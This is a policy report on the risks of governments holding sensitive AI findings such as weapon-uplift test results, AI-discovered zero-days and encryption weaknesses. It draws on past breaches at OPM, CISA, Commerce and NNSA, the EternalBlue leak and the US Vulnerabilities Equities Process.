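# Risks of concentrating sensitive AI findings inside governments

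## What sensitive AI findings are and why developers give them to governments

A sensitive AI finding is knowledge about an AI system, or produced by one, that could help someone cause serious harm. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI come across such findings when they test new models. In recent years they have started to share some of them with governments, mainly the US government, often before anyone else knows. A government that receives a finding can warn people and organize repairs. It also becomes one of very few holders (the companies, agencies or outside institutes that keep the finding), and outsiders have trouble seeing what it does with the knowledge.

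### Three examples

One kind of finding is a test result showing that a model can help with a weapon. These tests measure "uplift", which is how much more people achieve with the model's help than similar people achieve with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is taking public comments on a draft guide to such tests until February 22, 2027. A test might show, for example, that the model gets novices past a step where they normally fail when making a pathogen. An attacker who read that result would learn which model to use and for which step.

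A working attack on software is another kind of sensitive finding. Most programs contain flaws, and a flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day. Some AI models can now find flaws and write the code that exploits them. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, a July 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do both autonomously. Someone who obtains the finished code needs far less skill to use it than it took to write.

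The last example is a mathematical weakness in encryption. Encryption keeps messages and payments private with a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a weakness is a faster way to solve it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A software flaw usually affects one product, which its maker can update, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method, and the lasting remedy is to replace the method everywhere.

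How sensitive a finding is depends on who relies on the system it weakens. In July, Anthropic openly published two attacks that its model had helped to discover. One significantly weakens HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects any system in use. The weaknesses in the December statement concern encryption that people depend on, so the two companies restricted access and withheld their methods.

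### How findings reach the US government

A developer can report what it has found, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses. They did not mention a legal duty to do so in their statement. A developer can also sign a testing agreement that lets officials examine the model and produce their own findings. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

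Legal duties have played a smaller part in the United States. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an order by President Biden that required developers to give the government the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The paper also discusses the European Union's AI Act, which imposes reporting duties on providers of high-risk systems.

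In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signs the testing agreements. It is a small office within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and it tests models but has no power to regulate them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its name recently changed again because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported. NIST's official page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its agreements with companies date from its time as CAISI.

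By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop ordinary users. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, so findings can spread well beyond CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department. Access to a model without safeguards also lets officials generate findings that the company never reported.

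The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for code-breaking and electronic spying. It also helps protect government systems, especially military and classified networks. Both jobs draw on the same knowledge, because a weakness that NSA staff want to remove from American networks is one they could use to spy on foreign networks.

The government restricts classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. In general, officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery is not automatically classified. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which US law treats as secret no matter who works it out. The results of tests inside the government can also be classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and a company's engineers may then be unable to read the full results about their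 own model unless they hold clearances.

### The case for telling governments

Governments can act on a finding in ways an AI company cannot, partly because they have authority over military networks. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies told the public that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption standards that resist quantum computers and use different mathematics from most current encryption. It also told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods.

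Officials may also be better able to judge how serious a finding is. A company's biologists can see that a model's answer looks alarming, but the facts needed to judge how close it comes to a real weapon may be classified. Officials can also compare reports from several companies, which rarely show each other their results. This helps them judge the risk of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds what a holder is keeping secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses separately and did not say whether the weaknesses were the same. An official with both reports could tell, and a match would strongly suggest that a third laboratory, perhaps a hostile one, could find them too.

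*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) made an early and detailed version of this case, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. Its design comes from software security, where a person who finds a flaw commonly tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. A "finder" (a developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher) reports a dangerous capability to a "coordinator", preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the news gets out. The scheme works only while attackers do not know the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it.

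O'Brien and colleagues illustrated the idea with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company notices that its model has become much better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects such systems. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, and agencies then use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities across several industries. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. This outcome depends on the agencies having a year's head start and the skill to use it.

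It also depends on funding. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator alone would need about $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports. CAISI, which also has to run tests, gets $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) were mainly concerned with speed. They compared AI threats to terrorism and pandemics, where governments prepare for an emergency without knowing what form it will take or when it will happen. They doubted that officials would hear of trouble in time if they waited for companies to report it voluntarily. They recommended, among other measures, regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline with specialist staff, and resident inspectors inside the companies, like those used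 in nuclear safety.

### Why companies might keep quiet

O'Brien and colleagues also listed what discourages people from reporting. Companies feared that poor security elsewhere would let the information leak, exposing their trade secrets and damaging their reputations. Some findings are legally risky to obtain. A developer whose model worked out nuclear secrets might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act just by receiving the answer, and a tester who wants to confirm that a model has designed a controlled drug may have to make the drug. Employees and hired testers had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. No office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports.

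The Commerce Department has since partly filled that last gap by designating CAISI as the industry's main point of contact. The fear of leaks is harder to settle, because a company can judge the risk only by how well the government has protected other secrets.

### Concentration and its four risks

Findings are concentrated when only a few organizations hold them, one of them is a government, and nobody else has an independent copy or can check the holders' conclusions. The encryption weaknesses closely fit this description. At least two companies and parts of the US government know the details, and the companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot test the official assurance that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

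This secrecy is reasonable because each additional holder is another place from which a finding can leak, and early publication would help attackers before defenders had replaced anything vulnerable. Kolt and colleagues accepted the need for security, but they also wanted selected experts in universities and civil society groups to receive safety-critical information, provided those experts could keep it just as secure. They said any government body that receives reports should have the means to protect the information, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and independence. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a single reporting point, but advised it to collect only the minimum it needed to route each report.

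Four risks follow once a government holds a finding. The most obvious is theft, because an intruder or disloyal employee who gets into one agency can take several companies' findings at once. If political priorities change, new leaders may not feel bound by their predecessors' promises and could use a finding for a different purpose. An agency that can use a weakness against an adversary for military or intelligence purposes has a reason to leave it unrepaired, which keeps everyone else who relies on the same system exposed. When officials base policy on evidence that nobody else can examine, their mistakes are likely to last longer.

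The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

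Scrutiny has also narrowed, though it is less clear by how much. According to the same story, the center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST still lists new items from the center, however, including the draft guide to uplift tests and a notice about GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14. The White House completed a framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that Americans should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could ask for verifiable evidence.

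### How a finding differs from an ordinary record

Governments have long experience of guarding records, such as personnel files, tax returns and inspection reports. Each record describes a particular person or place, so a thief usually wants many of them, but an AI finding can be very small. For the attack on HAWK, which runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that proof is simple, because you can send someone the code and let them check that it recovers the secret keys. A thief could prove that a stolen attack works in the same way. Security systems that look for unusually large data transfers are unlikely to detect the theft of a few pages of mathematics, and a person who has understood the central idea can take it without copying anything.

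Nobody can recall a leaked finding or a stolen personal record. A fingerprint or date of birth identifies its owner for life, but a software attack stops working on each computer as soon as the owner installs the fix. The danger from the attack therefore ends once all affected computers are updated, and the holder's most useful decision is often how soon to get the flaw fixed.

That date varies a great deal between the three kinds of finding. A software maker can sometimes issue a correction within days, although many users install it late or never. Replacing encryption takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even after that, anyone who stored messages protected by a broken method could still decrypt them. If a model can help people make weapons, a developer that runs it on its own computers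 can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy. Defenders then have to restrict access to the other things needed to make the weapon, for example by asking DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

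## Break-ins at government agencies: personnel files and chemical plant security data

A company that fears leaks can judge the government mainly by its record with other secrets. The best-documented failure is the theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which became public in 2015. A break-in at CISA in January 2024 was much smaller, but the files at risk were more like AI findings because they included companies' own accounts of the weak points in their chemical plants.

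### The theft of personnel files

OPM handles employment for the federal government and, at the time, ran background checks for most agencies. People who applied for a security clearance had to give it intimate details about themselves and their close contacts. A file might record that someone had sought help for a mental health condition, used illegal drugs or run into financial trouble through gambling, according to the computer crime news site Krebs on Security (2016).

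The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. They dated the first known break-in to July 2012, based on malware that OPM didn't find until 2015.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) first learned of the breach on March 20, 2014, when US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told it that data was leaving its network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder for a while to learn the intruder's goals. During this time the intruder, whom the House Oversight Committee's staff labeled Hacker X1, copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background checks. In the committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), a witness who had worked on the response explained that the documents would show an attacker how the systems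 fitted together, and that some might contain account names, machine names or network addresses.

By late May, X1 was getting close to the background checks and had installed keystroke-logging software on several database administrators' computers. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," said Jeff Wagner, OPM's head of security operations, according to CBS News. On May 27 the agency expelled X1 in an operation it named the "Big Bang".

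A second intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in on May 7 with the credentials of someone at KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, and had installed malware and a backdoor that the Big Bang did not remove. In June, X2 opened a remote session on servers that supported the background checks and probably reached OPM's mainframe for the first time. The investigators' timeline, published in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), shows that X2 copied the background checks from July 3 until August. In October the intruders moved to an Interior Department data center that stored OPM's personnel records, and they copied those records on December 15. They took the fingerprints on or around March 26, 2015.

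OPM discovered the break-in on April 15, 2015. A contractor on its security team reported odd encrypted traffic, which the agency could inspect because it had installed a decryption tool the previous December. The traffic was connected to opmsecurity.org, an address that sounded like the agency's own. Someone had registered it a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America.

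Hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management copied background-check records on 21.5 million people and personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million of the people in the background-check records. Staff of the House Oversight Committee connected the thefts to two hacking groups that security firms have tied to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said only that the attack came from overseas.

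The public learned of the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in stages. In July 2014, after press reports, OPM admitted that intruders had copied some material that spring. It said they had taken no personal information but did not mention that the material described the background-check systems. OPM announced the loss of the personnel records on June 4, 2015, and the loss of the background checks on July 9. Between those dates, Chairman Jason Chaffetz said at the opening of a House Oversight Committee hearing that there was still a lot of confusion about what the thieves had obtained. The committee later concluded that OPM had misled the public about the damage and made false statements to Congress.

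### Why the theft succeeded

OPM's inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its managers, had reported security weaknesses since 2005, and the committee's staff found that OPM ignored those reports, according to The Hans India (2016). The staff blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

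Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's network when the intruders were active. The White House budget office had issued a policy several years earlier that called for a second proof of identity, such as a staff card, but OPM applied it to only a small fraction of its staff, according to GCN (2016). The committee's staff thought that OPM could have significantly delayed or limited the theft by adopting this measure in full when it first learned of the intruders.

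OPM also kept poor records of what happened on its network. It started logging traffic in and out of the main background-check system only in March 2014, after it learned of the first thefts. Investigators therefore had almost nothing to examine from the roughly 17 months starting in July 2012. A committee staff member told Nextgov that this was like having no security camera footage for those months. The totals above include only the losses that investigators could confirm.

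The House Oversight Committee's Democrats refused to endorse the report. In their *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Elijah Cummings, their most senior member, argued that it neglected the government's contractors. X2 had entered with a contractor's credentials, and the same campaign had also stolen information about federal employees from private companies. Cummings called the inadequate security requirements for contractors one of the most significant deficiencies the investigation had uncovered. The Democrats also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, who had resigned under pressure from Chaffetz. They pointed out that tools installed under Seymour had caught intruders whom the intelligence agencies had not noticed.

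The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Stronger rules for contractors might have kept X2 from getting the credentials, and a second proof of identity at OPM's own login would probably have stopped a thief who had only the password. OPM introduced that check for all its users and appointed new security managers only after the files were stolen.

The House Oversight Committee could issue subpoenas, but its investigation was slow and it had trouble reconstructing the loss, because OPM controlled most of the evidence and was reluctant to describe what had happened. When the committee asked about CyTech, a security firm that had demonstrated a product at OPM during the response, the agency's second reply contained one relevant document, a set of visitor logs more than 175 pages long with almost every entry blacked out. During the investigation, OPM also returned a device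 to CyTech with its contents erased. Committee staff saw a sample of the missing data in April 2016, and OPM had to get it from US-CERT.

The files stolen from OPM could help identify CIA officers, even though those officers were not in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so anyone who compared the stolen files with a list of State Department staff at an embassy could look for the names that were missing. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security. Krebs also reported that someone in the intelligence community had asked, without getting a good answer, whether intruders who could copy files for months unnoticed could also have changed some and given clearances to people who worked for them.

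### The chemical plants' security files

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program required US plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA, which is part of the department, kept the reports in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. As CISA (2024) explained in a letter to the companies, it contained:

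- surveys of the chemicals at each site, with details of their storage and the layout of the facility;
- assessments in which the plants analyzed their own security and its gaps, such as a lack of training or money;
- plans that described the security measures each plant had or intended to introduce;
- personal details of employees and visitors who needed to enter restricted areas, so that officials could check them against the government's list of suspected terrorists.

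An attacker could use the first three to choose a plant and plan a way in. DHS was more worried about the personal details of 506,191 people, because it thought much of the other information might be publicly available.

The intruder got in through an Ivanti device that let people connect to the system from outside. Attackers had been exploiting two flaws in the product since early December 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On January 19, 2024, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to protect themselves against the flaws. Its director, Jen Easterly, later wrote that CISA had rapidly complied with the directive on its own systems. Even so, on January 23 the intruder installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a machine remotely, on CISA's device. Ivanti did not release a full fix until January 31.

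CISA's letter to the companies implied that the agency had found the problem itself on January 26, but Easterly told Congress that a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors had alerted the agency on January 25 and 26. They also warned it about a second system, the CISA Gateway. CISA took the chemical system offline immediately and began a forensic investigation.

CISA's investigators found that the intruder had used the web shell several times over two days, but saw no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. CISA had also encrypted the files, and it told the companies that the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had.

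DHS was less reassuring in a notice it sent to Congress in April 2024, two months before the letter to the companies. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later published the notice with a letter of complaint to CISA. DHS wrote in the notice that the system was antiquated and gave investigators limited visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". DHS added that CISA had found copies of the encryption keys inside the same system, although the design should have made them invisible to the intruder. The letter to the companies did not mention the limited visibility or the copies of the keys.

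The intruder probably did not get the files, because the encryption was strong and the attack lasted only a few days. But the companies had to rely on CISA's assessment, and CISA had trouble being sure. By April, CISA had not identified the attacker, whose methods matched those of state-sponsored groups. In March 2025, Grassley complained that the agency had still not sent him the results of its forensic analysis.

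Notifying the people affected took even longer. CISA's letter to the companies is dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. The agency had never collected addresses for the workers and visitors whose details it checked, so it asked the companies to notify them voluntarily, without compensation.

Congress did not renew the program, and CISA's legal authority to run it lapsed on July 28, 2023, before the break-in. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA stopped companies from using the system that month but took it completely offline only after discovering the intrusion six months later. The filings remained an attractive target throughout, though companies no longer had to submit new ones.

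CISA still had the chemical plants' security filings after the break-in. In a November 2024 Federal Register notice, *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024), it confirmed that it "continues to possess and safeguard" the information. The program's own regulations, including its rules for protecting the filings, had become inactive, so CISA relied on a more general law that requires it to prevent unauthorized disclosure and to use such material only for official duties. It also kept granting access to people who could show that they needed the files. Applicants completed training first and then applied by email, because the online form had shut down along with the program.

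A company that reports an AI finding could end up in a similar position. President Biden's order on red-team results lasted little more than a year, and an agency may keep material it received under that order, or under a testing agreement, long after either has ended. Unless the agreement sets a date for deleting the material, the company has to rely on whatever protections remain.

### Two agencies that work with AI developers

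In 2023, attackers with ties to China read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI. In 2025, attackers broke into some systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. The NNSA has worked with AI developers on tests of nuclear risks.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official account of the Commerce case. The board, made up of government and private experts, found that a group known as Storm-0558 had entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and over 500 individuals, including the official and personal mailboxes of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The often-repeated figure of about 60,000 downloaded emails covers only the State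 Department.

When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the email service lets in anyone who presents a valid one. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens without needing a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but a flaw in how the service checked tokens let it open government mailboxes as well. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, which would have helped OPM, would not have stopped this attack because the group bypassed the login.

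The State Department detected the intrusion first. It had paid for a premium license that logged each time someone opened items in a mailbox, and its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual patterns in that log. The alert went off in mid-June. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. The board blamed Microsoft for a "cascade of security failures" and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

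The theft cannot have included CAISI's test results, because the Commerce Department had not yet set up the AI Safety Institute. But department leaders discuss sensitive matters by email, and today those could include what an unreleased model can do.

In the NNSA case, the attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. According to Cyber Daily, Energy Department press secretary Ben Dietderich said the attack began affecting the department, including the NNSA, on July 18, 2025, and involved only a small number of systems. He attributed the limited damage partly to the department's wide use of Microsoft's cloud services. Exchange Monitor reported that, according to Microsoft, three Chinese groups had been exploiting the SharePoint flaws since as early as July 7.

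The assurance about secrets came from a different source, an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025), who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. That statement is weaker than a public finding that nothing was taken, especially as it dates from the first week after the attack.

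In each of these cases the attackers got in through a supplier, which supports the Democrats' complaint about OPM. They used a contractor's login at OPM, an Ivanti device at CISA and a Microsoft product at the other two agencies. An AI company considering giving a finding to an agency therefore needs to ask about the agency's suppliers as well as its staff.

### How well the comparison fits AI findings

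X2 took more than a month to copy the background checks, long enough for a well-run agency to notice. A thief would copy a short AI finding too quickly for that. The State Department's alert is a better model for protecting such a finding, because it monitored who opened items in a mailbox, and an agency can monitor a single document the same way.

The manuals that X1 took are a closer parallel to a sensitive AI finding than the personnel files are. The theft was small and included no personal data, and OPM publicly played it down, but the committee's staff later described the manuals as a roadmap to OPM's systems. Officials who judge a breach by the number of people it affects could similarly underestimate the theft of an AI finding.

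Reporting rules encourage agencies to measure a breach by the number of people whose data it exposes. DHS declared the chemical break-in a "major incident", which it had to report to Congress, because the break-in put the personal details of at least 100,000 people at risk. A working attack on a cipher contains no personal data, so if a spy took one, officials would have to decide on other grounds whether the incident was serious enough to report, and they might do so in secret.

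Not knowing whether something was stolen is also a bigger problem when it is an AI finding. CISA could not rule out that the intruder had copied the chemical files, so it sent letters and advised people to change reused passwords. An agency that could not rule out the theft of a zero-day would have to assume it was stolen and get the maker to fix the flaw at once, even if it had planned to wait. If the finding were a weakness in widely used encryption, which nobody can replace quickly, the agency would have to choose between warning the public and hoping that the intruder had missed it.

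Krebs's question about altered files applies to AI findings too. An intruder who could edit a test result might make a dangerous model look safe or a rival company's model look dangerous. A developer with its own copy of the result would notice the change, but it could go unnoticed if the only full version was classified and the developer's staff had no clearances.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, since a short mathematical proof is easier to protect than a large database, partly because fewer people need to use it. In 2022, 14,252 people applied for permission to see protected chemical security information. A proof can stay on a computer with no internet connection, in a room that few people may enter, and there is no public evidence that any of the four break-ins reached a classified network. That protection weakens as soon as officials act on the finding, because they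 have to brief colleagues, warn other agencies and talk to the companies that will make the repairs. A classified network does not guarantee safety either, as the NSA's loss of some of its own hacking tools showed. Keeping findings at AI companies would not remove the risk, since they have had break-ins too.

There is no public evidence that any of these four intrusions exposed a sensitive AI finding. This is only weakly reassuring, because two of them happened before US agencies were testing advanced AI models. Outsiders also cannot tell whether someone has since stolen such a finding from a government. The agency that held it might have logs no better than OPM's and miss the theft. If it did notice, it would have good reason to classify the theft, since announcing it would alert other attackers that there was something worth looking for.

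## EternalBlue: a software flaw the NSA kept secret and lost

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it to spy on foreign networks for about five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group called the Shadow Brokers then published the tool, and within three months two destructive attacks had used it to spread around the world. EternalBlue is the best-documented public example of a government keeping a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and losing control of it. AI models now find zero-days in large numbers.

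### Years of use and a late warning

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's reasoning comes from former officials and employees who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017. By their account, quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), the people who used EternalBlue marveled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes one former official who called the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal". It also relays a former employee's worry that a target might notice the tool and turn it against the United States, which would leave the entire Defense Department vulnerable.

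The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted NSA tools for breaking into equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Some officials in Washington suspected a leaker like Edward Snowden, and others suspected that Russia had hacked into NSA headquarters. Fortune (2016) reported that by September investigators had discounted both explanations and were looking at the possibility that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got EternalBlue.

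Once NSA officials learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue, they told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, for every version of Windows it still supported, and the Shadow Brokers published the attack code on April 14. In between, NSA officials did not tell the public how severe the flaw was, as Goodin pointed out in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Administrators install important Windows fixes most months, and nobody told them that a ready-made attack using this flaw was about to appear.

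### WannaCry and NotPetya

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers, locking their owners' files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017). Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. The next day, Microsoft released fixes for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Its president, Brad Smith, complained that governments were stockpiling flaws they could not keep secret, and compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

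NotPetya followed on June 27. It began in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the cost of each attack in the billions of dollars, and a White House assessment put the cost of NotPetya alone above $10 billion. EternalBlue did not cause all of that damage, because NotPetya also spread with passwords it stole from infected machines and so reached some computers whose owners had installed the fix.

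The fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Defenders of the NSA can fairly say that victims had time to install it, but large organizations are slow to update, and some equipment is very hard to update. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first began using the tool, owners would have had about five years, and many more computers would have been protected. Some would still have been vulnerable, since nearly a million machines were still infected with an earlier worm, Conficker, six years after its discovery.

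### A Chinese group's copies

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had been using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Other researchers link Buckeye to China. Symantec does not name countries, and it attributed the tools to the "Equation Group", which CBS News explained is the name security companies use for the NSA.

By March 2016, Buckeye was using a version of DoublePulsar, a tool that the Shadow Brokers published alongside EternalBlue in April 2017. Buckeye's version differed from the published one, which suggested to Symantec (*Buckeye*) that the group had not obtained it from the same leak. The group combined it with an attack on a Windows zero-day, which Symantec reported to Microsoft in 2018. Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had used the tools on targets in the United States.

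Symantec did not know how Buckeye had got the tools. It thought Buckeye had most likely captured the code when the NSA attacked the group's computers, then worked out how to rebuild it. It had less evidence for two other possibilities, a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, listed the method as unknown.

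If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the NSA exposed its tool by using it. Whenever an agency uses a zero-day against a skilled opponent, it risks handing over a working copy. Some AI findings carry less of this risk. For example, an agency that finds a weakness in encryption can often use it on messages it has already intercepted, without sending anything to the target. It may therefore be able to use the weakness for years without anyone noticing, which makes it more tempting to keep secret.

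### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

US agencies make these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" is government jargon for the interests at stake. The process dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish its full charter until November 15, 2017, six months after WannaCry. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, described the choice as either alerting companies to a flaw or holding back for intelligence purposes.

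An agency that finds a flaw that is new to it and not publicly known is supposed to submit it for review. The other agencies then have a few days to say whether they have an interest in the outcome. If they disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can decide by vote. The board has ten members: the CIA, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat, so it organizes the process that decides whether it can keep secret the flaws it finds.

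The charter tells the board to weigh:

- how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would actually install a fix;
- how useful the flaw is for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and whether agencies have another way to get the same result;
- what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge came out;
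- what would happen to its relations with other countries.

Besides fully disclosing a flaw or staying silent about it, the board can publish advice that reduces the danger without revealing the flaw, or restrict how agencies use it. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision every year.

The process covers only flaws in information technology, so the board would not review a test result showing that an AI model helps people make a pathogen. The charter also allows exceptions where an agreement with a company or a foreign partner restricts what the government may disclose. An AI developer that gives an agency a zero-day under a confidentiality agreement, hoping to keep it safe, could therefore make it harder for the board to get the flaw fixed.

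Public reporting on the results is limited. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure doesn't show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. The board had considered 10 of them in earlier years, so the yearly reviews evidently do lead to some disclosures. But the government did not report how many flaws it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

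The process also has a weak legal basis. Andi Wilson, then at the think tank New America, said that this or the next administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Senators from both parties had introduced a bill in May 2017 to write the process into law, but it did not pass. Congress later required regular reports to its intelligence committees. As of 2026, the process still appears from the public record to be a policy that a president can change without asking Congress. China and the European Union, by contrast, now have laws that require companies to report certain software flaws to the state.

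### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else finds or steals it. The likelihood of rediscovery is therefore central to the board's decision, and two research teams tried to measure it in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined records of 207 working attacks from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them. In the median year, outsiders found and revealed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stock, a figure usually quoted as 5.7. The median for 90-day periods was 0.87 percent, and about 40 percent of the flaws became public over the whole 14 years.

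Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead studied flaws that people had reported to software makers. They collected 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, separate party reported it. Their first version, published in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent a year. The Hill contrasted this with RAND's figure in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

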